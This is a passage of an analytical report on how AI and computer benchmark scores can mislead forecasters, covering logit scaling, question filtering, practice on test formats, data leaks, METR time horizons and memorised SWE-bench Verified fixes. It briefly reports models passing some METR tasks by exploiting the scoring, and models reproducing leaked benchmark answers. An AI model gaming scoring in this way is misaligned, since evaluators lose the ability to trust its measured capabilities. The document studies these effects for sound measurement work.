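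This is good evidence that tuning didn't distort the long-run trend much, but scores could still have climbed steeply at the start. Suppose capability doubles every two years, and tuning adds one extra doubling during the first three years and nothing afterwards. After three years the score has risen 2.5 doublings, or 0.83 a year. After 18 years it has risen ten doublings, or 0.56 a year, close to the true 0.5. A plot of all 18 years would look nearly straight, but a forecaster who extended the line from the first three years would have predicted 15 doublings instead of ten, which is 32 times too high.

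TPC-B's prices suggest that the early gain was not much larger than in this example. The price per tps fell 16-fold from the first result to the best, over three or four years. At Gray and Levine's long-run rate, it would have fallen four- to sixfold in that time, which leaves a factor of about three or four, or one and a half to two doublings, for the early gain. This estimate may be too high, because it compares a single first result with the best of about 130.

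The choice of measure matters too. Poess and Nambiar averaged all the results, while the record series keeps only the highest. Dividing by the number of processors also removes much of the growth in system size, which was a large part of the TPC-A and TPC-C records. Some of that growth remains because the number of disks per processor rose from 12 to over 100.

"Moore's law" is also an imprecise standard. Gray and Levine take it to mean a 100-fold improvement per decade, or a doubling about every 18 months, while doubling every two years gives only a 32-fold improvement. Over 18 years the two versions differ by a factor of about eight, so a series can resemble Moore's law even if tuning accounts for one or two of its doublings.

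By the late 2000s, database vendors seem to have had little left to learn about running TPC-C. Kevin Closson had noticed that the leading commercial databases all reached similar throughput per processor core, and in 2007 he wrote, "It's a hardware benchmark folks" (quoted in HammerDB's *CPU-Intensive vs I/O-Intensive Database Benchmarking*). Once every vendor has tuned its software about equally well, differences in score mostly reflect the hardware.

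### What rule revisions do to the series

The rules also changed several times during the long trend. TPC-C's first major revision came in October 1993, a month after the council passed its ban on specials. Revision 5, which became official in February 2001, lengthened the measurement period from 20 minutes to two hours and changed how vendors calculated prices.

A stricter rule can lower the score of an unchanged machine. For example, if a system slows down after half an hour, the two-hour test will record the slowdown but the 20-minute test won't. A trend line fitted across such a change is too flat, because part of the real improvement only offsets the drop caused by the new rule. But if the old rules allowed gains that appeared only on the test, removing those gains brings later scores closer to real ability. So revisions can make a series more erratic from year to year and still make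 its long-run slope more accurate.

Changes in pricing rules can move a trend even when performance stays the same. TPC-D prices included five years of maintenance, while TPC-C prices in Poess and Nambiar's account included three. Dropping two of the five years of maintenance would have cut the total price of the February 1999 Starfire system by about 13%.

Replacing a test altogether breaks the series, as when SPEC retires a suite. Gray and Levine could still compare the rates of improvement on TPC-A and TPC-C, because a rate doesn't depend on the unit. The same comparison would have been unreliable with TPC-D, because most of the gain in its last year came from a technique that its main successor did not allow.

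## Do AI benchmarks climb fastest when they are new?

Some benchmarks do climb fastest when they are new. The best reported score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question-and-answer test, nearly tripled within three weeks of the test's release in January 2025. METR's time horizons, by contrast, have grown faster in recent years than in early ones. But comparing early growth with late growth takes more care with AI scores than with supercomputer speeds, because most AI scores are percentages.

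### How a percentage scale bends the curve

A percentage can't go above 100, so its curve has to flatten eventually. On a hard test it also starts slowly. The usual remedy is to convert the score p into a logit, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, a score of 50% is 0, 73% is about 1, 88% is about 2 and 12% is about −2. The logit is the inverse of the S-shaped function σ in the model of Ho and colleagues, so it turns a score of σ(α(C − D)) into α(C − D). If a benchmark's difficulty D stays fixed and capability C grows steadily, the score rises by the same number of logits every year.

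Suppose the best models start at 5% and gain two logits a year. The last two columns show the results for the same models if 5% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, so that no model can get them right.

| Year | True score | Gain in points | Score with 5% faulty questions | Apparent gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | – | 4.8% | – |
| 1 | 28.0% | 23.0 | 26.6% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 74.2% | 46.2 | 70.5% | 1.9 |
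| 3 | 95.5% | 21.3 | 90.7% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 3.9 | 94.4% | 0.5 |

When a score improves at a constant rate in logits, its yearly gain in percentage points can double and then halve. One logit corresponds to about 25 points near a score of 50% but fewer than five near 5% or 95%. Scores on a hard new test should therefore rise slowly at first, and an early surge from a low score needs an explanation other than the scale.

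The rate in logits also depends on the test. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gain 0.55 capability units a year. A test's α is the number of logits its scores rise per capability unit, on a scale where an older test called WinoGrande has an α of 1. For scores to rise two logits a year, a test would need an α of about 3.6. α is high when a test's questions are all about equally hard, since a model that can answer one can then answer most of them. Such a test goes from nearly unsolved to nearly solved quickly, whatever its age.

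### Ceilings and floors

Faulty questions make steady progress look like a stall in year four, even when scores are converted to logits. A forecaster could easily mistake this for the end of maturation. If the true ceiling c is known, ln(s / (c − s)) recovers the right growth rate from the score s, but the result is very sensitive to c when s is close to it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which is 0.35 logits assuming a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI's audit found material flaws in at least 82 of the 500 problems. If no model could pass any of those, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the same rise would be 1.2 logits, more than three times as fast. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher than 84%, because a model that had seen the original fix during training could pass a problem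 whose tests reject other correct solutions.

Multiple-choice tests also have a floor. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 30% means it knows about 7% of the answers, and a score of 40% means it knows 20%. Between those two scores, the measured score rises by 0.4 logits, but the share of answers the model knows rises by 1.3 logits. Guessing therefore makes early growth look smaller than it is, and faulty questions do the same to late growth.

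Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard the newest tests are, because most models score close to zero on them, where the S-curve is nearly flat. That would make the first strong result look like a bigger advance than it was.

### Humanity's Last Exam in its first 16 months

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam* on 24 January 2025. The test covers mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities, and each question has a definite answer that a grader can check. The first two scores below come from Fortune (2025). The next three come from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a list of mostly self-reported results, and the last comes from LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

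| Date | Benchmark age | System | Score | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | launch | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | about 9% | −2.3 |
| February 2025 | under 3 weeks | OpenAI's deep research | 26.6% | −1.0 |
| July 2025 | 6 months | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4% | −0.2 |
| February 2026 | 13 months | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | −0.2 |
| April 2026 | 15 months | Kimi K2.6 | 54.0% | 0.2 |
| About May 2026 | 16 months | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | 0.6 |

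The record gained 2.1 logits in the first six months and 0.8 in the next ten, so it rose more than four times as fast early on. The logit scale already corrects for the way percentages bend a trend line. Of the 2.9 logits gained in total, 1.3 came in the first three weeks.

The later part of the series is much less certain, because the lists give different scores. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026) gives the best scores on 20 May 2026 as 44.7% and 46.4%, about 18 points below LLM Stats. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* explains that such gaps arise because the official leaderboard leaves out models that use tools such as web search, and other lists often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions. If Octagon AI's figure is the right one to compare with the launch scores, the record gained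 2.2 logits in 16 months, or about 1.6 a year, and the series gives little evidence of when the growth happened.

The seven flat months may also be misleading. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of a model on each question and combines their work. When a later model matched its score, that could have reflected real progress in what a single, cheaper run can do, but a series of record scores doesn't show such progress.

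A benchmark's age is also a poor predictor of how high models score on it. ARC-AGI-2 is part of François Chollet's ARC-AGI series of visual puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. It came out in March 2025, two months after Humanity's Last Exam. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 a week after it had failed to reach 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. Both tests were then about a year old, yet the system's score was at least 1.7 logits higher on ARC-AGI-2. Puzzles of a single type probably vary less in difficulty than exam questions from hundreds of fields, so scores would climb faster once models could solve some of them.

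### Questions chosen because models failed them

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started low partly by design. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the exam's developers filtered the questions against the best language models of the time, as the makers of an earlier test, HellaSwag, had done. The filter removes questions that those models get right, so the exam is harder for them than for other models of the same ability.

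Suppose two models, A and B, each answer a random 20% of a large pool of questions correctly, independently of each other. If the benchmark's developers remove every question that A got right, A scores zero on the rest and B still scores 20%. The leaderboard then shows a jump from 0% to 20% when B is added, though B is no better than A.

Real models tend to succeed on the same questions, which shrinks the effect. Suppose both models always answer a tenth of the pool correctly, and each has a one-in-nine chance on any other question. Both still score 20% on the whole pool. After the developers remove the questions that A got right, B scores 11% on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' successes on METR's tasks, so some overlap in easy questions is more realistic than none.

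Model A won't stay at exactly zero either. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so it will get a few of the questions it failed right on a second attempt. Phan and colleagues used o1 as one of the filter models, so part of o1's 9% score may have come from second attempts.

Filtering lowers the scores of the models used in the filter, but it lowers newer models' scores only to the extent that they make the same mistakes. It can therefore explain some of the rise from 9% to 26.6%, but very little of the rise from 26.6% to 44.4%, because neither deep research nor Grok 4 Heavy existed when the developers chose the questions. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by excluding the models used in the filter from the trend line.

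The exam also changed after its release. In February 2025, Fortune reported that it had more than 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, which runs the official leaderboard, two rounds of review by experts and organisers produced 2,700 public questions. After community feedback, the organisers removed questions whose answers people could find by searching, which left 2,500. Those questions offered some of the easiest points for a system that browses the web, so Deep research, which does, might have scored lower than 26.6% on the final version. The early jump would then be smaller, and the later climb steeper, than in the table.

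### Weak first attempts

The first people to run a model on a new test may use a poor prompt, leave out tools the model could have used or stop it too soon. Later runs can then score higher by fixing these problems. Deep research had a big advantage over the first entries on all of these points, since it could search the web and spend 5 to 30 minutes on a task. But it was also built on a newer model, o3, so its lead over o1 reflects both better software and a better model.

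Scores for a single model under different conditions give an idea of how much the conditions matter:

| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% | 51.4% | 0.3 |
| Muse Spark, Humanity's Last Exam | 42.8% | 58.4% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% | 1.6 |

The higher Gemini score comes from Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists models that ran as agents, alternating between reasoning and actions, on 2,158 text-only questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. The two scores for Muse Spark, a model from Meta, come from There's An AI For That and LLM Stats, and the conditions behind the higher one are unclear. The CORE-Bench pair, from Nicholas Carlini's rerun with Claude Code, is the cleanest comparison because the model and tasks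 were the same.

If better testing conditions also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 0.3 to 0.6 logits in early 2025, they would explain between a fifth and a half of the jump in the first three weeks. They can't explain all of the improvement since launch, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower score, which There's An AI For That lists as a result from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, is about five times o1's score at launch.

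Rerunning models on a benchmark doesn't always raise their scores. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on its old tasks with both versions. GPT-4o's time horizon fell by 35%, from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and o3's fell by 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 34%, and the other two changed by less than 10%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) concludes that the old software had probably suited GPT-4o and o3 slightly better. The newer software thus didn't raise scores across the board, and the largest change, GPT-4o's, was only about 0.6 doublings.

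METR's procedure probably explains the difference. Before the real test, METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs every task six times and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. Most of the learning that would gradually raise the record on a public leaderboard therefore happens before METR publishes a result.

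### Time horizons with no early surge

METR tested models from different years on the same tasks and measured each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit. METR's series shows no early surge, as we would expect if benchmark age were the main reason for such surges.

In the later version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and that of o3 (2025) at 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changed the doubling time, which was 204 days. Growth then sped up. METR estimated that the horizon doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024.

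METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish still doubles every 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5 had managed a little over five hours in late 2025. Reaching a 40-hour week from there takes about three doublings, or about eleven months at that rate.

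The update also had to address a shortage of long tasks. The previous set had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could hardly tell strong models apart because there were so few tasks left that the model usually failed. The November version adds much longer tasks.

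It also adds tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The logit of a zero success rate is undefined, so the evaluation-design task can't yet contribute to a trend line. When the first useful design appears, the rise will look very large on a logarithmic scale even though it means little.

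### How the choice of tasks changes the slope

METR's revision of its tasks shows that the slope can change a great deal without any change in the models. On the 2025 tasks, the late-2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 138 minutes. On the revised tasks, the figures were 3.6 and 214 minutes. The gap between the two models was therefore 4.0 doublings on the 2025 tasks and 5.9 on the revised ones. Over the 21 months between their releases, the horizon doubled every 159 days on the 2025 tasks and every 109 days on the revised ones.

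METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. METR had also removed or rewritten some old tasks that models could pass by exploiting the scoring, and this probably mattered too.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in the same data. The original method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, using a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI models. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to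 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

The best models crossed the flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The trend for those years may therefore overstate how fast ability grew. But the flat stretch can't fully explain the faster growth since 2024, because that growth continued beyond 30 minutes. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. That is slower than a doubling every 89 days but far faster than one every 207 days. The comparison uses only two models, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

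Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people's failed attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people remains untested. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and growth has been faster than the trend line shows.

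### Why horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled twice as fast

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. From late 2023 through 2024, those horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Both sets of tasks are mostly software work, so the gap is a hint of how much a public leaderboard might exaggerate growth.

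Kwa and colleagues attribute the faster apparent progress on SWE-bench Verified to its time estimates. The people who labelled the benchmark estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors started without that knowledge and took far longer than estimated on the easiest problems. Weaker models solve mainly easy problems, so the low estimates understate their time horizons and make later models' gains look larger than they were.

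Over a year, a 70-day doubling time gives roughly 2.7 more doublings than a 143-day one, a factor of about six. For this error to explain the whole difference, the labels would have to understate the time for easy problems about six times as much as for hard ones. In a separate small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the 18-fold gap applied to the easiest problems and the fivefold gap to the hardest, the error would be a factor of 3.6, which would explain about 1.8 of the 2.7 doublings.

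The labels could plausibly explain most of the gap, but perhaps not all. The rest may come from developers learning how to run their own models on the benchmark, or from training that helped specifically with this kind of problem. Even if tuning accounted for all of the remaining 0.9 doublings, it would have contributed much less than it did to the Graph500 record, where it added six doublings in two years.

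### Other explanations for the speed-up since 2024

*METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reasoning resembles the argument about tuning, because a developer can raise the share from 1% to 50% only once, and after that the spending can grow no faster than the total budget. But these gains are in the models, so rerunning an old model wouldn't reveal them, and they could begin when a benchmark is several years old. The 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

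Another possibility is that AI now speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic from early November. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. If so, a trend line fitted to the early years would be too low, the reverse of what happened with Graph500.

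Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the time horizons reflect ordinary work at all. Naam compares horizons for 80% success, estimated from a broad index of AI capability, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. This comparison covers only four months and uses estimated horizons instead of METR's measured ones. If the gap keeps widening, some of the growth in time horizons occurs only on tests.

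### Which causes appear in the computing records

Supercomputer and AI benchmarks are most alike in their weak first attempts. Summit's HPL-AI score more than tripled on the same chips as engineers learned to run the test, and Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled when Carlini reran the test with different software around the model. Such gains can come much faster in AI. Oak Ridge and Nvidia needed more than two years to get them from Summit, while Carlini's rerun took days, so most of them could come in an AI benchmark's first weeks. This may be why so much of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam came at the start.

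Changes to the questions also have precedents in older computer benchmarks. Removing searchable questions from Humanity's Last Exam is much like the TPC's tightening of its rules, and METR's new task set changed the growth rate, as a new SPEC suite can.

Supercomputer benchmarks have no real counterpart to question filtering. The founders of Graph500 chose a kind of work that supercomputers did badly, but they didn't test Intrepid on thousands of graphs and keep the ones it searched slowly. Supercomputer speed scores also have no maximum, can't be raised by guessing, and don't rely on an answer key that might contain errors. They don't depend on anyone's estimate of how long a person would take, either.

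Of these AI-specific effects, filtering makes early growth look too fast, while a percentage scale and a guessing floor make it look too slow. Scores on a multiple-choice test can therefore stay flat at first while models improve rapidly, and part of a steep early rise on a filtered test can come from models no better than those used to filter it.

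## How much of an AI score comes from preparing for the test?

Preparation can account for most of the apparent progress between one generation of models and the next. In a study of 56 language models, newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing by 7 points on a knowledge test and 19 points on school mathematics. After all 56 were given the same practice, the gap shrank to about half a point on each test. Leaked answers usually add less to scores, but they helped make SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding test, useless for comparing the best models.

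### Leaks, practice and selection

A leak can prepare a model for a test by putting the test's questions or answers in its training data. A model that has memorized an answer gets that question right but is no better at anything else, so the gain is limited to that test.

Developers can also train a model on tasks of the same form as the test's, without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. Some developers add exam-style questions and answers to the training text. Others choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. Such practice may teach a real skill, or it may produce a catch-up gain by helping a model show what it already knows. Any gain is test-only to the extent that it appears only in the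 test's format.

Checking training data for leaked test items doesn't remove the effect of practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items, including items from a test called Terminal-Bench, to find copies and close paraphrases. Even if such a check finds none, the agents have still practised the kind of work that Terminal-Bench tests.

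Researchers can also choose methods by their test scores. If a team tries fifty settings and keeps the one that scores best, part of its lead is luck on those particular questions and won't carry over to others. Testing many unpublished variants of a model and publishing only the best score has a similar effect.

### The same practice for every model

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't directly see how much practice each model had already received. Instead, they gave every model the same large amount of practice and compared the results. They used 56 open base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions. They estimated the computation used to train each model as six times its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training text.

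The two main tests were MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each test, the researchers fitted this equation:

score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the training compute, c marks the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because developers began to mention exam-style training data in their reports around then. Moving the date by two months in either direction gave similar results.

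Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems, and retested them. The gap shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The extra training helped older models a lot and newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar training.

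Scores after practice still rose steadily with compute, so the gap didn't vanish because every model had hit the same ceiling. To check whether their training settings had favoured the older models, the researchers gave the newer ones the best settings they could find, which changed the gap on MMLU by only one point.

The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead using only older models. They gave copies of the older models practice for the tests and compared them with the originals. The practised copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had.

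Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In that format, the newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers listed the options as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. When they removed the list from MMLU, the lead there fell from 6.8 points to 0.8.

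The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but knew no more than the older ones. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised them should also do well when the questions aren't multiple-choice. For a forecaster who uses MMLU to track knowledge, the older models' scores were too low, which accounts for most of the newer models' lead.

The researchers repeated the comparison on five newer tests:

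| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Gap after the same practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Only the last two gaps remained significant after practice. The practice material may have suited those tests less well. For example, most of its questions had four options, while MMLU Pro's have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

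A leaderboard adopted GPQA and MuSR in 2024, partly because its organisers believed that models hadn't seen the questions, since access to GPQA was restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still scored higher than older ones on both, but the lead disappeared when all models had equal practice. Scores on a new benchmark can therefore reflect years of practice from its first day, and replacing an old test with a new one of the same form doesn't remove that effect.

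Practice also changes when a score starts to climb. The older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their training compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they needed 23 times less compute to beat guessing. So when the best score on a test stays near the guessing level for years and then shoots up, the date of the jump may partly reflect when developers began training models for that kind of test.

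The result most relevant to trend lines is the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute. When models had equal practice, that improvement was about six times smaller on MMLU and five times smaller on GSM8K. The comparison holds compute fixed, so these reductions don't apply to the gains leading models made by using more compute. All 56 models date from mid-2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to today's best models.

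### Retesting with new questions

Researchers can also check a score with a fresh test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had competed intensely on both for almost ten years and had routinely chosen their methods by the scores. Recht and colleagues collected new images from the original sources, labelled them following the original instructions, and ran existing models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

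Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test images than on the old ones for ImageNet, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues divided the drop into an "adaptivity gap", which comes from fitting methods to the old test images, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and random error. Random error accounted for about one point. To separate the other two, they compared models from different years. Later models came after more rounds of selection by test score, so a large adaptivity gap should have made them lose more accuracy.

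Models kept nearly the same ranking on new ImageNet images, and later models lost slightly fewer points than earlier ones. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 56.5% on the old images and 44.0% on the new ones, while the best model of 2018 scored 82.9% and 72.2%. In logits, the gap between these two models was 1.3 on the old images and 1.2 on the new ones. Choosing models by their test scores could therefore have made the trend about a tenth too steep in logits, but it had no such effect in percentage points.

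Models scored 11.7 points lower on a new set of ImageNet images than on the original set, mostly because the new images were harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the method for matching the new images to the old ones was biased. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the drop unexplained. A lower score on a fresh test is therefore weak evidence of preparation unless someone has checked that the new questions are equally hard.

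Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care to match difficulty. They created GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, without help from any language model. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 remained after checks and a final selection to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new test was no harder.

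The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Some families of models, including Microsoft's Phi and most Mistral models, did consistently worse. Scores tended to fall further for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word, which suggests they had partly memorised the test. But the best models of the time showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved over half of the new problems.

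The drop of at most 8% on GSM1k is consistent with the 19-point lead that vanished in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. GSM1k has the same form as GSM8K, so practice on school mathematics raises both scores equally. A fresh test of the same form can therefore detect leaks and lucky choices of method, but not practice. Detecting practice requires either equal training for every model or a test of a different form.

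### Tuning old methods as carefully as new ones

Preparation can also create a trend when researchers tune their own method carefully and compare it with a poorly tuned old one. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found this in metric learning, which trains a system to judge how similar two images are. Papers in the field often reported that new methods more than doubled the performance of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

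Much of the reported improvement in metric learning came from unequal comparisons. Some papers combined their new method with a better image-recognition network than the old methods had used. On a test with photographs of birds, replacing one standard network with another raised accuracy from 41% to 51% before any metric learning. Many papers also copied low scores for the old methods from a 2016 paper, whose versions of those methods used only a small part of the available data. Most papers had no separate data for choosing settings, so the researchers checked accuracy on the test images during training and reported the best result.

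Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and the same automated search for settings, which used only the training data. They then trained each method ten times and averaged the results:

| Test images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the 14 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The 2006 method scored highest on the bird benchmark and came within four points of the best score on the other two. Published results had risen steeply, but in this comparison the trend was almost flat.

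This finding is compatible with the ImageNet study. Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new images and found that the progress was real. Musgrave and colleagues looked at the causes of progress and found that better networks and more careful tuning had contributed far more than the new methods. A forecaster who extended the trend in published scores would have counted gains that the old methods could also have made as progress in the field.

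### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI noted in June 2025 that over 80% of these 500 problems came from five projects, and that models were probably familiar with the code because it was all public.

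A score on SWE-bench Verified also depends on the software around the model, as Carlini's rerun showed for CORE-Bench. If developers improved that software during the benchmark's first years, part of the rise in its record score was a catch-up gain, like those that follow weak first attempts on other tests. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran every model with the same software, a simple agent, but the models used it very differently. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took an average of 46 actions per problem and scored 72.8%, while GPT-5.4-mini took 11 and scored 46.8%. Software that encouraged a model to explore more might narrow such a gap, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

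The evidence of leaks is stronger. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the bug report didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later version of the project that had introduced a setting with that name.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Given little more than one problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the full fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word.

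Flaws in the tests made this memory more useful. In 35.5% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a certain function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the problem didn't mention.

The 31 near-impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. Solving them may not account for that rise, since earlier record-holders could have solved some of them too. But they show why OpenAI stopped trusting small gains near the top of the range.

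*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review in which a third of successful SWE-bench fixes had the solution in the bug report or its comments. It also cites a study in which models named the file to be changed, without looking it up, up to 76% of the time. But they also did so up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark, so much of their success was probably good guessing.

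To measure how much familiarity affects scores, Chen and colleagues reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing its behaviour or the bug.

| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 0.3 |
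| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 0.3 |

The Gemini model ran only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why it lost the most. For comparison, the record rose 0.35 logits in the last six-month period before OpenAI's announcement.

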